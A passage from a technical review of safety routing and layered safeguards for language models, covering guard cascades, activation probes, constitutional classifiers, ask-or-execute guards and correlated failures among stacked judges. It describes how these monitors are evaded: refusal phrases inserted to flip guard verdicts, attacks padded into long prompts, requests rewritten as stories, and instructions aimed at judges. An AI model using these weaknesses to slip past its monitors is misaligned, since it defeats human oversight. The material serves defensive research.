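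These records can't show how much routing helps when several models have serious but different weaknesses. The five configurations contain only four distinct models, and the main comparisons cover one of AgentDojo's fifteen families of attack. When Bhatti and Vaddina removed the safest configurations, a router reduced harm by 2.9 points compared with the configuration chosen in advance, but task completion was 6.5 points lower. They don't count this as evidence for routing, because they had used the test results to decide which configurations to remove.

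Adding a defence made a much larger difference. For GPT-4o, the strongest defence in the records cut harm from 47.7% to 6.8% on the same family of attacks. An operator choosing among fixed options should therefore compare combinations of model and defence, since a weaker model with a good defence may be safer than a stronger model without one.

A router could also decide again after each tool result, when the malicious text is visible. Bhatti and Vaddina tested whether a classifier could predict harm at that stage. When both the tasks and the attack families were new to the classifier, it ranked harmful runs above harmless ones about 70% of the time, both before and after the text appeared, so reading the text didn't measurably improve its predictions. They couldn't test switching models mid-run because every recorded run used one model throughout.

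### Rerouting when the model doesn't recognise malicious text

Some systems could rely on the model's own recognition instead of a separate classifier. If the model says that a tool result contains malicious text, the system lets it continue, since it is already declining to follow the text. If the model says nothing, the system passes the task to a fallback model. (In these experiments, the fallback model isn't necessarily less capable.)

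Bhatti and Vaddina found that when the first model gets worse at recognising malicious texts, harm in the whole system can rise or fall, depending on the fallback model. In an invented example, the first model recognises 600 of 1,000 malicious texts, and the fallback model follows 10% of the other 400, which gives 40 harmful outcomes. The texts then change, and the first model recognises only 300. Harmful outcomes rise to 140 if the fallback model follows 20% of the other 700, but fall to 14 if it follows only 2%.

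Bhatti and Vaddina reconstructed this result offline from recorded runs, without running the combined system. They assumed that recognition comes before any harmful action, and they used the fallback model's separate runs to stand in for a handover. The direction of the effect also depended heavily on one of the fallback models. The result is a reason to test the whole system, including its fallback model, but it is not an estimate of how much harm such a system would cause.

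### Why SCRouter's gains look larger

SCRouter, from Zhang and colleagues, closed nearly half of the gap between random choice and a perfect router, even on unseen sources. Bhatti and Vaddina found that choosing a model for each request gave almost no gain on held-out categories. The results are compatible because the two studies used different baselines, metrics and workloads.

Zhang and colleagues compare SCRouter with seven other routing methods but give no score for a fixed combination of model and token budget chosen on training data. They report that the best fixed combination falls well short of a perfect router in every query category. Routing could therefore improve on a good fixed choice, but these results don't show how much of that improvement SCRouter achieves.

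SCRouter's metric starts at random choice, so a good fixed model can score well without any routing. In the *LLMRouterBench* averages that Shihab and colleagues list, random choice was 48.8% accurate, the Best Single model 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the perfect router 91.6%. On a scale like SCRouter's, where random choice scores 0 and a perfect router 100, the Best Single model scores 45 and the best router 54. Another router, RouterDC, was 61.3% accurate and scores 29, although an operator would get better accuracy from the Best Single model. SCRouter's metric also averages over many levels of cost, so its results aren't directly comparable with these scores. But a router with a high score on such a scale may have a large gain over a fixed model, a small one or none.

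The metric can also penalise some of the other routers because they choose only the model and can't shorten its answers. Zhang and colleagues give these routers the same score as random choice at any cost below that of the cheapest model at its default length. This penalty doesn't explain SCRouter's lead over R2-Router and RADAR, which can choose the same short answers.

The difference in workload is probably the most important. All of Bhatti and Vaddina's main test requests were harmful, so one cautious model could do well on all of them. About half of SCRouterBench tests usefulness, so a fixed model has to compromise between usefulness and security. Of the two invented models in the SCRouter example, the large one has a utility of 0.8 and a security of 0.4, and the small one has 0.4 and 0.9. If half the requests test utility and half test security, the large model averages 0.60, the small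 one 0.65, and a router that always recognises the kind of request 0.85. If every request is a security query, the small model alone scores 0.90 and the router can't improve on it.

SCRouter's task is also easier in one respect, because it can gain a lot by distinguishing ordinary queries from security queries. Bhatti and Vaddina's router had to make a finer distinction, predicting which of several models would fail on a particular harmful request. *LLMRouterBench* gives some support for this explanation. Its leading routers did about as well as a rule that assigns each dataset to the model that does best on it, which suggests that they mostly learned broad differences between subjects.

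### The comparison that would decide

Most of the data for a direct test already exist. SCRouterBench covers every combination of model and token budget, so researchers could score any fixed choice without generating new answers. They could choose the best fixed combination at each cost level on the training sources, freeze it, and compare it with SCRouter query by query on the unseen sources. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend freezing the baseline this way and publishing results for each request. They looked for earlier evaluations of safety routing to rescore but found none with the necessary data.

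The test should include a second baseline that uses two fixed combinations, one for ordinary queries and one for security queries, with SCRouter's own probe choosing between them. If SCRouter beat the single combination but only tied with the pair, its gain would come from recognising the kind of query, and an operator could use the pair, which is simpler. If it also beat the pair on unseen sources, that would be good evidence for choosing a model for each individual request. SCRouter will probably beat the single combination, because the models rank so differently on utility and security, but it is much harder to predict whether it would beat the pair.

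Researchers would need to report harmful answers, usefulness and wrong refusals separately, because an average depends on the mix of traffic. In the example with two invented models, if only 1% of requests were security queries, the large model would average 0.796 and the perfect router 0.801. The averages would differ by only 0.005, even though the router would raise the security score from 0.4 to 0.9 on the few requests that can do serious damage. The benchmark would also need harmless requests that look harmful, and new answers to them from all the models, to test whether the router avoids the extra refusals that come with a single cautious model.

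## Experiments on cheap filters that pass hard cases to costly ones

Routing can also apply to safeguards. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that having an equally capable model check every interaction could double the cost of a system. A cascade avoids most of that expense by running a cheap filter on everything and a costly one only on the cases the first passes on.

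### SafeRoute, a router between two guard models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (*SafeRoute*, 2025) built such a system from two versions of the guard model Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested both guards on 1,689 requests and answers from the public dataset WildGuardMix, 282 of them harmful. The F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.670 for the small guard and 0.705 for the large one.

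An ideal combination would use the large guard's verdict only where the small guard is wrong and the large one is right. It would score 0.810, well above either guard alone, and would rely on the large guard for only 86 cases (5.09%).

The combination can beat both guards because they make different mistakes. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on nearly the same test, the small guard caught 64.2% of the harmful answers and the large one 62.4%. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply roughly 180 errors for the small guard and 145 for the large one, with only about 90 in common, which are the only errors the ideal combination would make. By the same estimate, the large guard does better because it raises fewer false alarms, and about 30% of the harmful answers get past both guards, so no router could catch them by choosing between the two.

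The ideal combination requires knowing the right answer in advance, so Lee and colleagues trained a router to approximate it. They labelled each training example 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one right, and 0 otherwise. Because few examples had the label 1, they added seven paraphrases of each example. The router, a small neural network, learned to predict the label from the numbers in the small guard's last layer, which the small guard uses to produce its own verdict. The small guard has already computed these numbers, so the router adds little computation. If the router's score is above a threshold, the input goes to the large guard for the verdict.

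When Lee and colleagues gave the router features from a separate text encoder instead of the small guard's internal state, it fitted the training data but did badly on new examples. The guard's internal state probably contains signs of its uncertainty that a separate encoder can't detect.

The router was much better at finding hard cases than a rule that escalates whenever the small guard is uncertain. On WildGuardMix, its F1 score for identifying hard cases was 0.543, compared with 0.295 for the uncertainty rule. These scores measure the routing decision, so they aren't comparable with the guards' scores above. Averaged over six test sets, the router scored 0.496 and the uncertainty rule 0.347. As in Jitkrittum and colleagues' work on deferral, a small model's uncertainty doesn't show whether the large model would do better. The uncertainty rule scored higher on one test set, however, with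 0.417 to the router's 0.350 on OpenAI's moderation data.

Lee and colleagues show the whole system's F1 score and its use of the large guard only in charts. They say the system is clearly more accurate than the small guard and comparable to the large one, and that it has a shorter delay than the other routing methods on most test sets. The router therefore seems to recover the large guard's accuracy with less computation, but not most of the additional gain that the ideal combination offers.

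They also prove a limit on how far the router can fall short:

$$R_{\text{router}} \le R_{\text{ideal}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong choice})}.$$

Here $R$ is the average prediction loss, and $M$ measures how much the two guards' losses differ. Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed gap requires cutting the rate of wrong choices to a quarter. Lee and colleagues found that the router was more accurate when it also received the large guard's internal state, but the system was then slower than running the large guard on everything.

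### Anthropic's probe and classifier

In Anthropic's second generation of constitutional classifiers, the stage that uses less compute is a linear probe on the primary model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues arrived at this design after trying a cascade of two language models. The first model was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic.

If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute to read an exchange, the earlier cascade used about 0.43 units per exchange, with 0.33 going to the smaller classifier and 0.10 to the larger one. The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of the total, so passing on fewer exchanges could save little more. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. With a probe that passes on 5.5% of traffic, compute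 falls to about 0.055 units per exchange, which is consistent with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The probe reads numbers from every layer of the primary model as that model writes each token. In tests on recorded attacks, a probe on all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

Training such a probe is harder than it looks, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score partway through. An answer that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin with a harmless paragraph of chemistry. If training treated every token of that answer as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it, and weight the training loss at position $t$ by

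$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so training doesn't penalise the probe for passing the harmless opening. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, most of the weight falls on the highest score, so training penalises a confident false alarm heavily.

When the probe's score crosses its threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe, because the final score is a weighted average:

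$$0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Combining the probe with an external classifier helps because their scores are less correlated than those of two external classifiers. In the experiment that showed this benefit, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data. This makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

The table compares the four systems tested. The computation figures are relative to the pair of separate input and output classifiers. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

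| System | Computation | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system refuses far less often than Anthropic's first published system, but about a third more often than the two intermediate systems. The probe saved a great deal of computation but caused some additional refusals. In the earlier comparison on recorded attacks, it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which hurts users like the student with the toxin paper.

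The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found vulnerabilities in the final system at about a quarter of the rate for the separate classifiers. But at the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the final system and the exchange classifier could easily be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and bounties between some of the tests, and the systems protected different primary models.

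Testers also looked for universal jailbreaks that get all eight questions answered at half the usual detail. They had found four for the separate classifiers, but found none for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the most capable attackers would fail too.

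Some of these disguises also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request and disguise the answer. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Google's probes for Gemini

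Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to catch with a filter that uses little compute, because an attacker's request to find a flaw in code can look almost the same as a defender's.

In their cascade, a probe score below a lower threshold clears the request, a score above an upper threshold flags it, and a language model judges everything in between. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can clear an exchange alone but needs the classifier to refuse one. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They separately report that a cascade of the probe and Flash can have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These results are good evidence that a cascade is much cheaper but weak evidence that it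 is more accurate, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

The error measure also affects the result. Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. An operator more worried about missed attacks than false alarms would choose different thresholds and might prefer a different probe.

Long prompts caused the biggest problem. To save computation, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, often to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts, because a few harmful sentences barely change the average. Probes that use only the highest-scoring tokens caught almost all of the attacks, but one version also flagged 82% of harmless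 long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages the score over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much computation.

The next table compares the selected probe's miss rates with Flash's, when each works alone.

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
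|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that Gemini rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe matched or beat Flash on three kinds of attack, but missed about twice as many of the gradual conversations and rewritten requests as Flash did. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

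### What the cheap filter misses

All these cascades share a limit: the costly filter never sees what the cheap one misses. If the cheap filter clears a share $m_1$ of harmful cases and the costly one misses a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the cascade misses

$$m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2.$$

If the first filter misses 5% of harmful cases ($m_1$) and the second misses 10% of those it receives ($m_2$), the cascade misses 14.5%. Even a perfect second filter would not catch the 5% that the first never passes on. SafeRoute has the same weakness whenever its router treats an input as easy but the small guard misjudges it.

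In the Gemini results, Flash would have caught many of the rewritten requests that the probe missed, but a cascade would send it only the requests in the probe's uncertain range. The cascade would do better than the probe's 42.5% miss rate suggests, since that figure comes from a single threshold and some of the missed requests would fall in that range. But a rewritten request that the probe scored low would get through however good the second model was.

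Developers can lower the first filter's threshold so that it clears fewer cases. Anthropic's probe, for example, passes on far more exchanges than the system refuses. It is hard to know whether the threshold is low enough. For the cascade of two language models, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the smaller classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections, but this doesn't show that it would flag new kinds of attack. A probe that scores an answer continuously is harder to evade, because an attack has to keep the score low until the answer is complete.

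An operator could also send a random sample of cleared traffic to the costly filter, but this would find few harmful requests. In the hypothetical system with 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, suppose the cheap filter clears 5% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones. A random check of 1% of the cleared traffic would cover about 940 requests and have about a 39% chance of including a harmful one. Operators therefore also need to test the cheap filter with deliberate attacks, including some that weren't used to set its threshold.

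### When guards mistake signs of refusal for safety

A filter that uses more compute can still misjudge a case, and refusal training can contribute to the error. Feng and colleagues found that adding a short refusal to a harmful answer could make a guard model classify it as harmless, even though all the harmful content remained.

The researchers suspected that guard models learn from their training data to treat refusals as harmless. Developers need both harmless and harmful answers to dangerous requests to train a guard to judge answers. They often get the harmless ones from models with refusal training and the harmful ones from models without it. In WildGuardMix's training data, half of the 21,286 answers to harmful requests are refusals, all labelled harmless. In GR-Train, another training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data can score well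 by recognising refusals without checking whether harmful content follows.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families. They inserted one of three refusal expressions into each harmful answer and changed nothing else. As a control, they inserted one of three sentences that didn't express refusal. They then counted the harmful answers for which at least one of the three insertions changed a guard's correct verdict from harmful to harmless. The table shows the results for the five guards whose training data they could trace. These results are for the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardMix's test data, with the insertion at the start of the answer.

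| Guard | Training data | Changed by a refusal expression | Changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard-7B normally caught 67.4% of these harmful answers, so the refusal expressions made it miss more than half of those it would otherwise have flagged. The system would then not block those answers, fall back to another model, or take any other action that a flag triggers.

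The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe answers that also offer alternatives, explain a danger or redirect the conversation, so refusing was not the only sign of a safe answer. This result supports the explanation based on training data but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways and Feng and colleagues didn't train the same guard on both kinds of data.

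Five of the guards also separately judge whether the answer is a refusal. When an expression changed the verdict on harm, it also changed the refusal verdict in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. Mistaking the whole answer for a refusal therefore doesn't fully explain the changed harm verdicts, and an operator can't reliably find the affected answers by looking for a change in the refusal label.

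Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable, which matters for cascades because the small guard processes every input. On the same test, the expressions changed 18.1% of verdicts for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 and 6.4% for the 8-billion version, the two guards that SafeRoute combines. SafeRoute's router would need to classify the altered answers as hard cases, but it uses the same internal state that produces the small guard's mistaken verdict. Neither study tested whether the router would send these answers to the larger guard.

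Feng and colleagues also developed a fix that doesn't require retraining the guard. They used 300 examples in which a refusal expression had changed the verdict to identify the internal components most responsible, then switched those components off (between 0.7% and 8.6% of those considered). Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The average F1 score for detecting harm barely changed (from 75.3% to 75.0%), and the guards still recognised nearly all genuine refusals.

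The repair also worked when the expressions appeared elsewhere in the answer and on other datasets. But the main tests used the same three expressions as the repair, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker looking for new ones. GuardReasoner-1B remained vulnerable on 11.7% of the harmful answers. Feng and colleagues inserted all the expressions themselves, so their figures don't show how often a model's ordinary answers combine a refusal with harmful content.

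An operator can reduce this conflict without weakening refusal training by training and testing the guard on both harmful answers that contain refusals and safe answers that don't. Giving the guard the request along with the answer isn't enough, since the guards in this study already received both.

### SAFETY SENTRY and the choice to ask

An agent's action may be acceptable for one user and unacceptable for another, and more computation alone can't settle which. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard model that chooses, before each action, whether to execute it, refuse it or ask the user, who acts as the second judge, to confirm it.

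The guard has 4 billion parameters and reads the task, the previous steps, the proposed action and any stored notes about the user's preferences. It computes probabilities $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$ for executing, asking and refusing. If $p_R$ is the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

$$q = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

and executes the action if $q$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. If $q$ is lower, it asks. An operator can raise $\tau$ to make the guard ask more often, without retraining it. In the tests, the threshold that best balanced the two errors was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

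No setting of $\tau$ can turn a refusal into permission, but $q$ does not depend on $p_R$. Suppose the probabilities are 0.41 for executing, 0.19 for asking and 0.40 for refusing. Executing is slightly more likely than refusing, and $q$ is 0.683, so with $\tau$ at 0.68 the guard executes the action despite assigning a 40% probability to refusal. An operator could prevent this by having the guard ask whenever $p_R$ exceeds a chosen limit.

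Chen and colleagues collected training data by running agents on nine real applications, including email, medical records and code hosting, which they installed on their own servers. They also added examples from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

On 1,436 test steps, SAFETY SENTRY chose correctly 91.0% of the time. The best of 18 other models, Claude Opus 4.7, was correct 72.7% of the time, and the model that Chen and colleagues trained to make SAFETY SENTRY scored 52.0% before training. SAFETY SENTRY refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed without asking, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about.

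The comparison favours SAFETY SENTRY because the other models had no training on this task. Part of its lead may come from learning where Chen and colleagues draw the line between asking and executing. They also picked the main threshold on the test data, although a threshold chosen on separate data gave similar results. Human agreement with the test labels was 92%, so the test couldn't reliably measure much further improvement.

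The lead was smaller on an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training, where SAFETY SENTRY scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%. SAFETY SENTRY still refused 93.5% of the actions it should have refused, but it asked unnecessarily about 16.5% of those it should have executed. The safety floor therefore transferred to the new service better than the threshold for asking did, and an operator would probably need to adjust $\tau$ for each new application.

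SAFETY SENTRY also adapted to users. Chen and colleagues tested it on actions whose correct treatment changed when the guard received a note about the user, such as a request to confirm anything irreversible. SAFETY SENTRY's accuracy was 88.4% without the notes and 87.0% with them, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%.

SAFETY SENTRY took 1.57 seconds per step, adding about 42% to the agent's own 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3 took only 0.15 seconds, but it gave no reason and no question for the user. The extra delay would be noticeable in a task with dozens of steps, so an operator might run SAFETY SENTRY only on actions that change something.

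Asking the user also moves part of the risk to them. Chen and colleagues warn that frequent prompts teach people to approve requests without reading them, but they score only the guard's choice and don't measure how people respond. If users approved 90% of the harmful actions that the guard referred to them, asking would stop only 10% of those actions. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds of the user's time and may also make them less careful with the next one.

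## Measurements of shared failures in stacked safeguards

SAFETY SENTRY puts a single guard model in front of an agent's actions. Many developers stack several checks there instead, expecting each one to catch most of what the others miss. Yang tested this expectation on 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, such as running a shell command or changing a database. A safeguard should block 560 of them, only warn about 180, and allow the 379 that are harmless.

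The stack had five layers. One was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. The judges didn't receive the written description that came with each action, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

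The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, which is close to the measured 1.3% (7 of 560). Haiku also missed 10.5%, so Haiku and Opus would both miss 1.1% of the actions if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2% (29 of 560). Opus missed about half of the actions that Haiku missed, while the rules missed only 12% of those that Opus missed.

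Even if a router could identify every case that one judge misses, sending those cases to a similar judge would therefore catch about half of them at best.

### Counting equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

Here $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would together miss a share $P$ of the actions. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, so $g$ is 0.105, and $P$ is 0.052. The result is $\ln P / \ln g = -2.96 / -2.25$, or 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent layer would add. For the rules and Opus, the result is 2.06, slightly more than two independent layers.

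The count can exceed 1 even when a second layer adds nothing. Suppose one filter misses 5% of harmful actions, and a second misses all of those plus others, for a total of 20%. Then $P$ is 5%, the same as for the first filter alone, but $g$ is 10% and the count is 1.30. Yang therefore gives the minimum possible count for each stack, the value it would have if the misses overlapped completely.

| Stack | Equivalent layers, referral counted as a miss | Minimum possible | Equivalent layers, referral counted as a catch |
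|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 1.21–1.57 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 1.80–2.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 1.79 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2.25 |

If a referral to a person counts as a miss, the four judges together missed 19 harmful actions. The rules combined with a single judge missed 7 to 14, depending on the judge, and used one model call instead of four. The figure for all five layers is uncertain because together they missed only two actions.

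Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but found a clear one in all six pairs of judges. These results don't prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang set a test for independence before collecting the final data, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed it. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data fit anything from a moderate negative association to a strong positive one.

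### Judges from different companies

A router that defers to another company's judge for a second opinion may reduce the overlap little more than one that stays with the same company. Yang tested a DeepSeek model as a judge on 431 of the harmful actions. Its pairings with the four other judges gave counts of 1.26 to 1.34, almost the same as for two Claude judges (1.22 to 1.32). Pairs with GPT-5.5 were slightly higher, at 1.34 to 1.44, but the records for that judge don't include the exact version or settings, so the difference may have another cause.

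Part of the overlap arises because some actions are hard for every judge. Yang estimated how much by grouping actions according to how many of the other layers missed them. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on which layers were used to measure it and how referrals were counted. The data don't show what explains the rest. Disguised commands don't seem to, since they got past two judges at once no more often than plain ones, and perhaps less often.

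*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models understand their teammates and found that shared difficulty alone predicts 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as there would be if the models erred independently. Mixing different models removed the extra overlap in errors seen between copies of one model, but not the overlap due to difficulty.

### A rule pack that added nothing to the stack

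Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals as misses). A developer testing only the rules would consider this a good upgrade.

To find out what the pack added to a stack, Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but the rules caught. The total over the four groups was 86 both with and without the pack. On the set of actions where the pack helped most, the judges had already caught every additional action that it caught.

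On the same actions, the pack even lowered the count of equivalent layers for the rules and one judge, from 1.75–2.05 to 1.56–1.88, although each pair missed as many actions as before. The count fell because the rules missed fewer actions on their own while the joint miss rate stayed the same, which the formula treats as greater overlap. The count is useful for finding layers that fail differently, but an operator who used it as a target might reject a harmless improvement.

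By the same measure, a fourth judge added 22 catches. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns added 9, even though it missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, while the rule pack improved a good layer but added nothing. This is a single pack with fewer than 20 new catches, so it doesn't show that rule packs are usually redundant. But it shows that a layer's accuracy alone can mislead, so an operator choosing a second judge should test it on the actions that the first one misses.

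### Whether a referral to a person counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. The other judges referred between 2 and 17, and the rules referred 3. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was by far the most accurate judge. If a referral counts as a miss, it missed 9.8%, close to the 10.9% for Opus.

This choice changed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that made the most of them:

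- GPT-5.5 was either the most accurate judge by a wide margin or an ordinary one.
- Its misses were either less correlated with those of the other judges or about as correlated.
- The rules with one judge beat two judges in either 6 or 12 of 12 comparisons on one set of actions.
- Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges caught either 21 more actions or 13.
- The apparent benefit of using judges from two companies was either noticeable or about half as large.

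The right choice depends on what happens after the referral. If reviewers stop a share $r$ of the harmful actions that GPT-5.5 refers to them, its effective miss rate is

$$1.4\% + 8.4\% \times (1-r).$$

This is 1.4% with perfect reviewers and 5.6% with reviewers who approve half of the harmful actions. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show where a real system would fall in this range. The same problem affects any router that escalates to people. A developer who counts every escalation as a success can improve the score by escalating more often.

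### A judge that changed during the test

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. The switch followed a refusal in 12 of these batches. In 36, only the model name recorded with each call showed the switch.

Yang had planned to use only the batches from the more common version if this happened. That would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions with verdicts from all five layers, so Yang dropped the plan and reported all the batches together. The older version had judged 79% of the harmful actions in one set but only 32% in another, so any comparison of Opus between those sets is partly a comparison of the two versions. The main finding still holds, because neither version's misses were noticeably correlated with those of the rules.

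To check how much versions matter, Yang ran the Claude judges again and confirmed the version on every call. The middle judge, now Sonnet 4.6, missed 21 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4 in the earlier run. If a provider replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 without notice, the operator would have a much more permissive judge at the same settings. Some of the difference may come from how the test was run, since an older set of verdicts recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and 6 false alarms.

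The overlap in misses was much more stable than these error rates. In the new run, with referrals counted as misses, two judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18. Switching a judge to another version of the same model can therefore change how often it flags actions without making its misses much more independent.

### Where the rules stopped helping

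The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the three sets, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third, which covers areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the first two sets and patched them after failures on the other.

A layer that misses 53% of harmful actions is of limited use even if its misses are independent of its partner's, because it still lets through about half of what its partner misses. On the third set, the rules with one judge did significantly better than two judges in only 1 of 12 comparisons, even with referrals counted as misses. The count of equivalent layers was still 1.75 to 2.05, but the minimum for layers this unequal was 1.54 to 1.73.

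All three sets came from the project that produced the rules, so Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky code snippets from another team. Every layer missed most of them. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rules and a judge were nearly independent in the main result, but here they were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. They still overlapped less than the misses of two judges did.

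None of these tests included an attacker who adapts. Someone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them, and can include instructions aimed at the judges in the action's text. The results support using rules alongside a judge for the kinds of action the rules cover, but not treating the pair as two independent barriers against a determined attacker.

### Seven safeguards under attack

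Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, used an adaptive attacker, a program that kept rewriting harmful requests to get past each safeguard. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old open-weight model. These included text filters, a guard model, two probes and a prompt that encouraged refusals. All 15 pairs that they could measure had positively correlated failures, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. They suggested that the safeguards shared a weakness because all seven protected the same model.

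Their revised paper, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, no longer supports this explanation. The earlier experiment had used the same random numbers in attacks on different safeguards. If neither safeguard blocked a request or affected the search, the program repeated the same attack, and the results matched only for that reason.

In the new experiment, each attack used its own random numbers. Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked the model three times without safeguards, to measure how often the attack succeeded on the same tasks anyway. Pairs of these runs had an average φ of 0.62. The highest φ for any two safeguards was 0.646, a difference much smaller than the variation between the unprotected runs. The correlation was real, but the experiment gave no evidence that it came from the particular safeguards. Much of the correlation came from the tasks, because some harmful requests were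 much easier to get answered than others.

This also weakens Yang's comparison with the earlier paper. The correlations between Yang's judges are similar in size to the earlier ones, but the earlier ones partly reflect how repeatable the attack was. Yang's don't, because every judge received the same fixed actions.

The control would be equally useful for a router that falls back to a similarly trained model. A developer could attack the primary model twice, measure how much the successful attacks overlap, and compare that with the overlap between the primary and fallback models. If the two overlaps are about equal, switching models adds no more variety than trying the primary model again. The fallback model may still be safer if it refuses more often overall.

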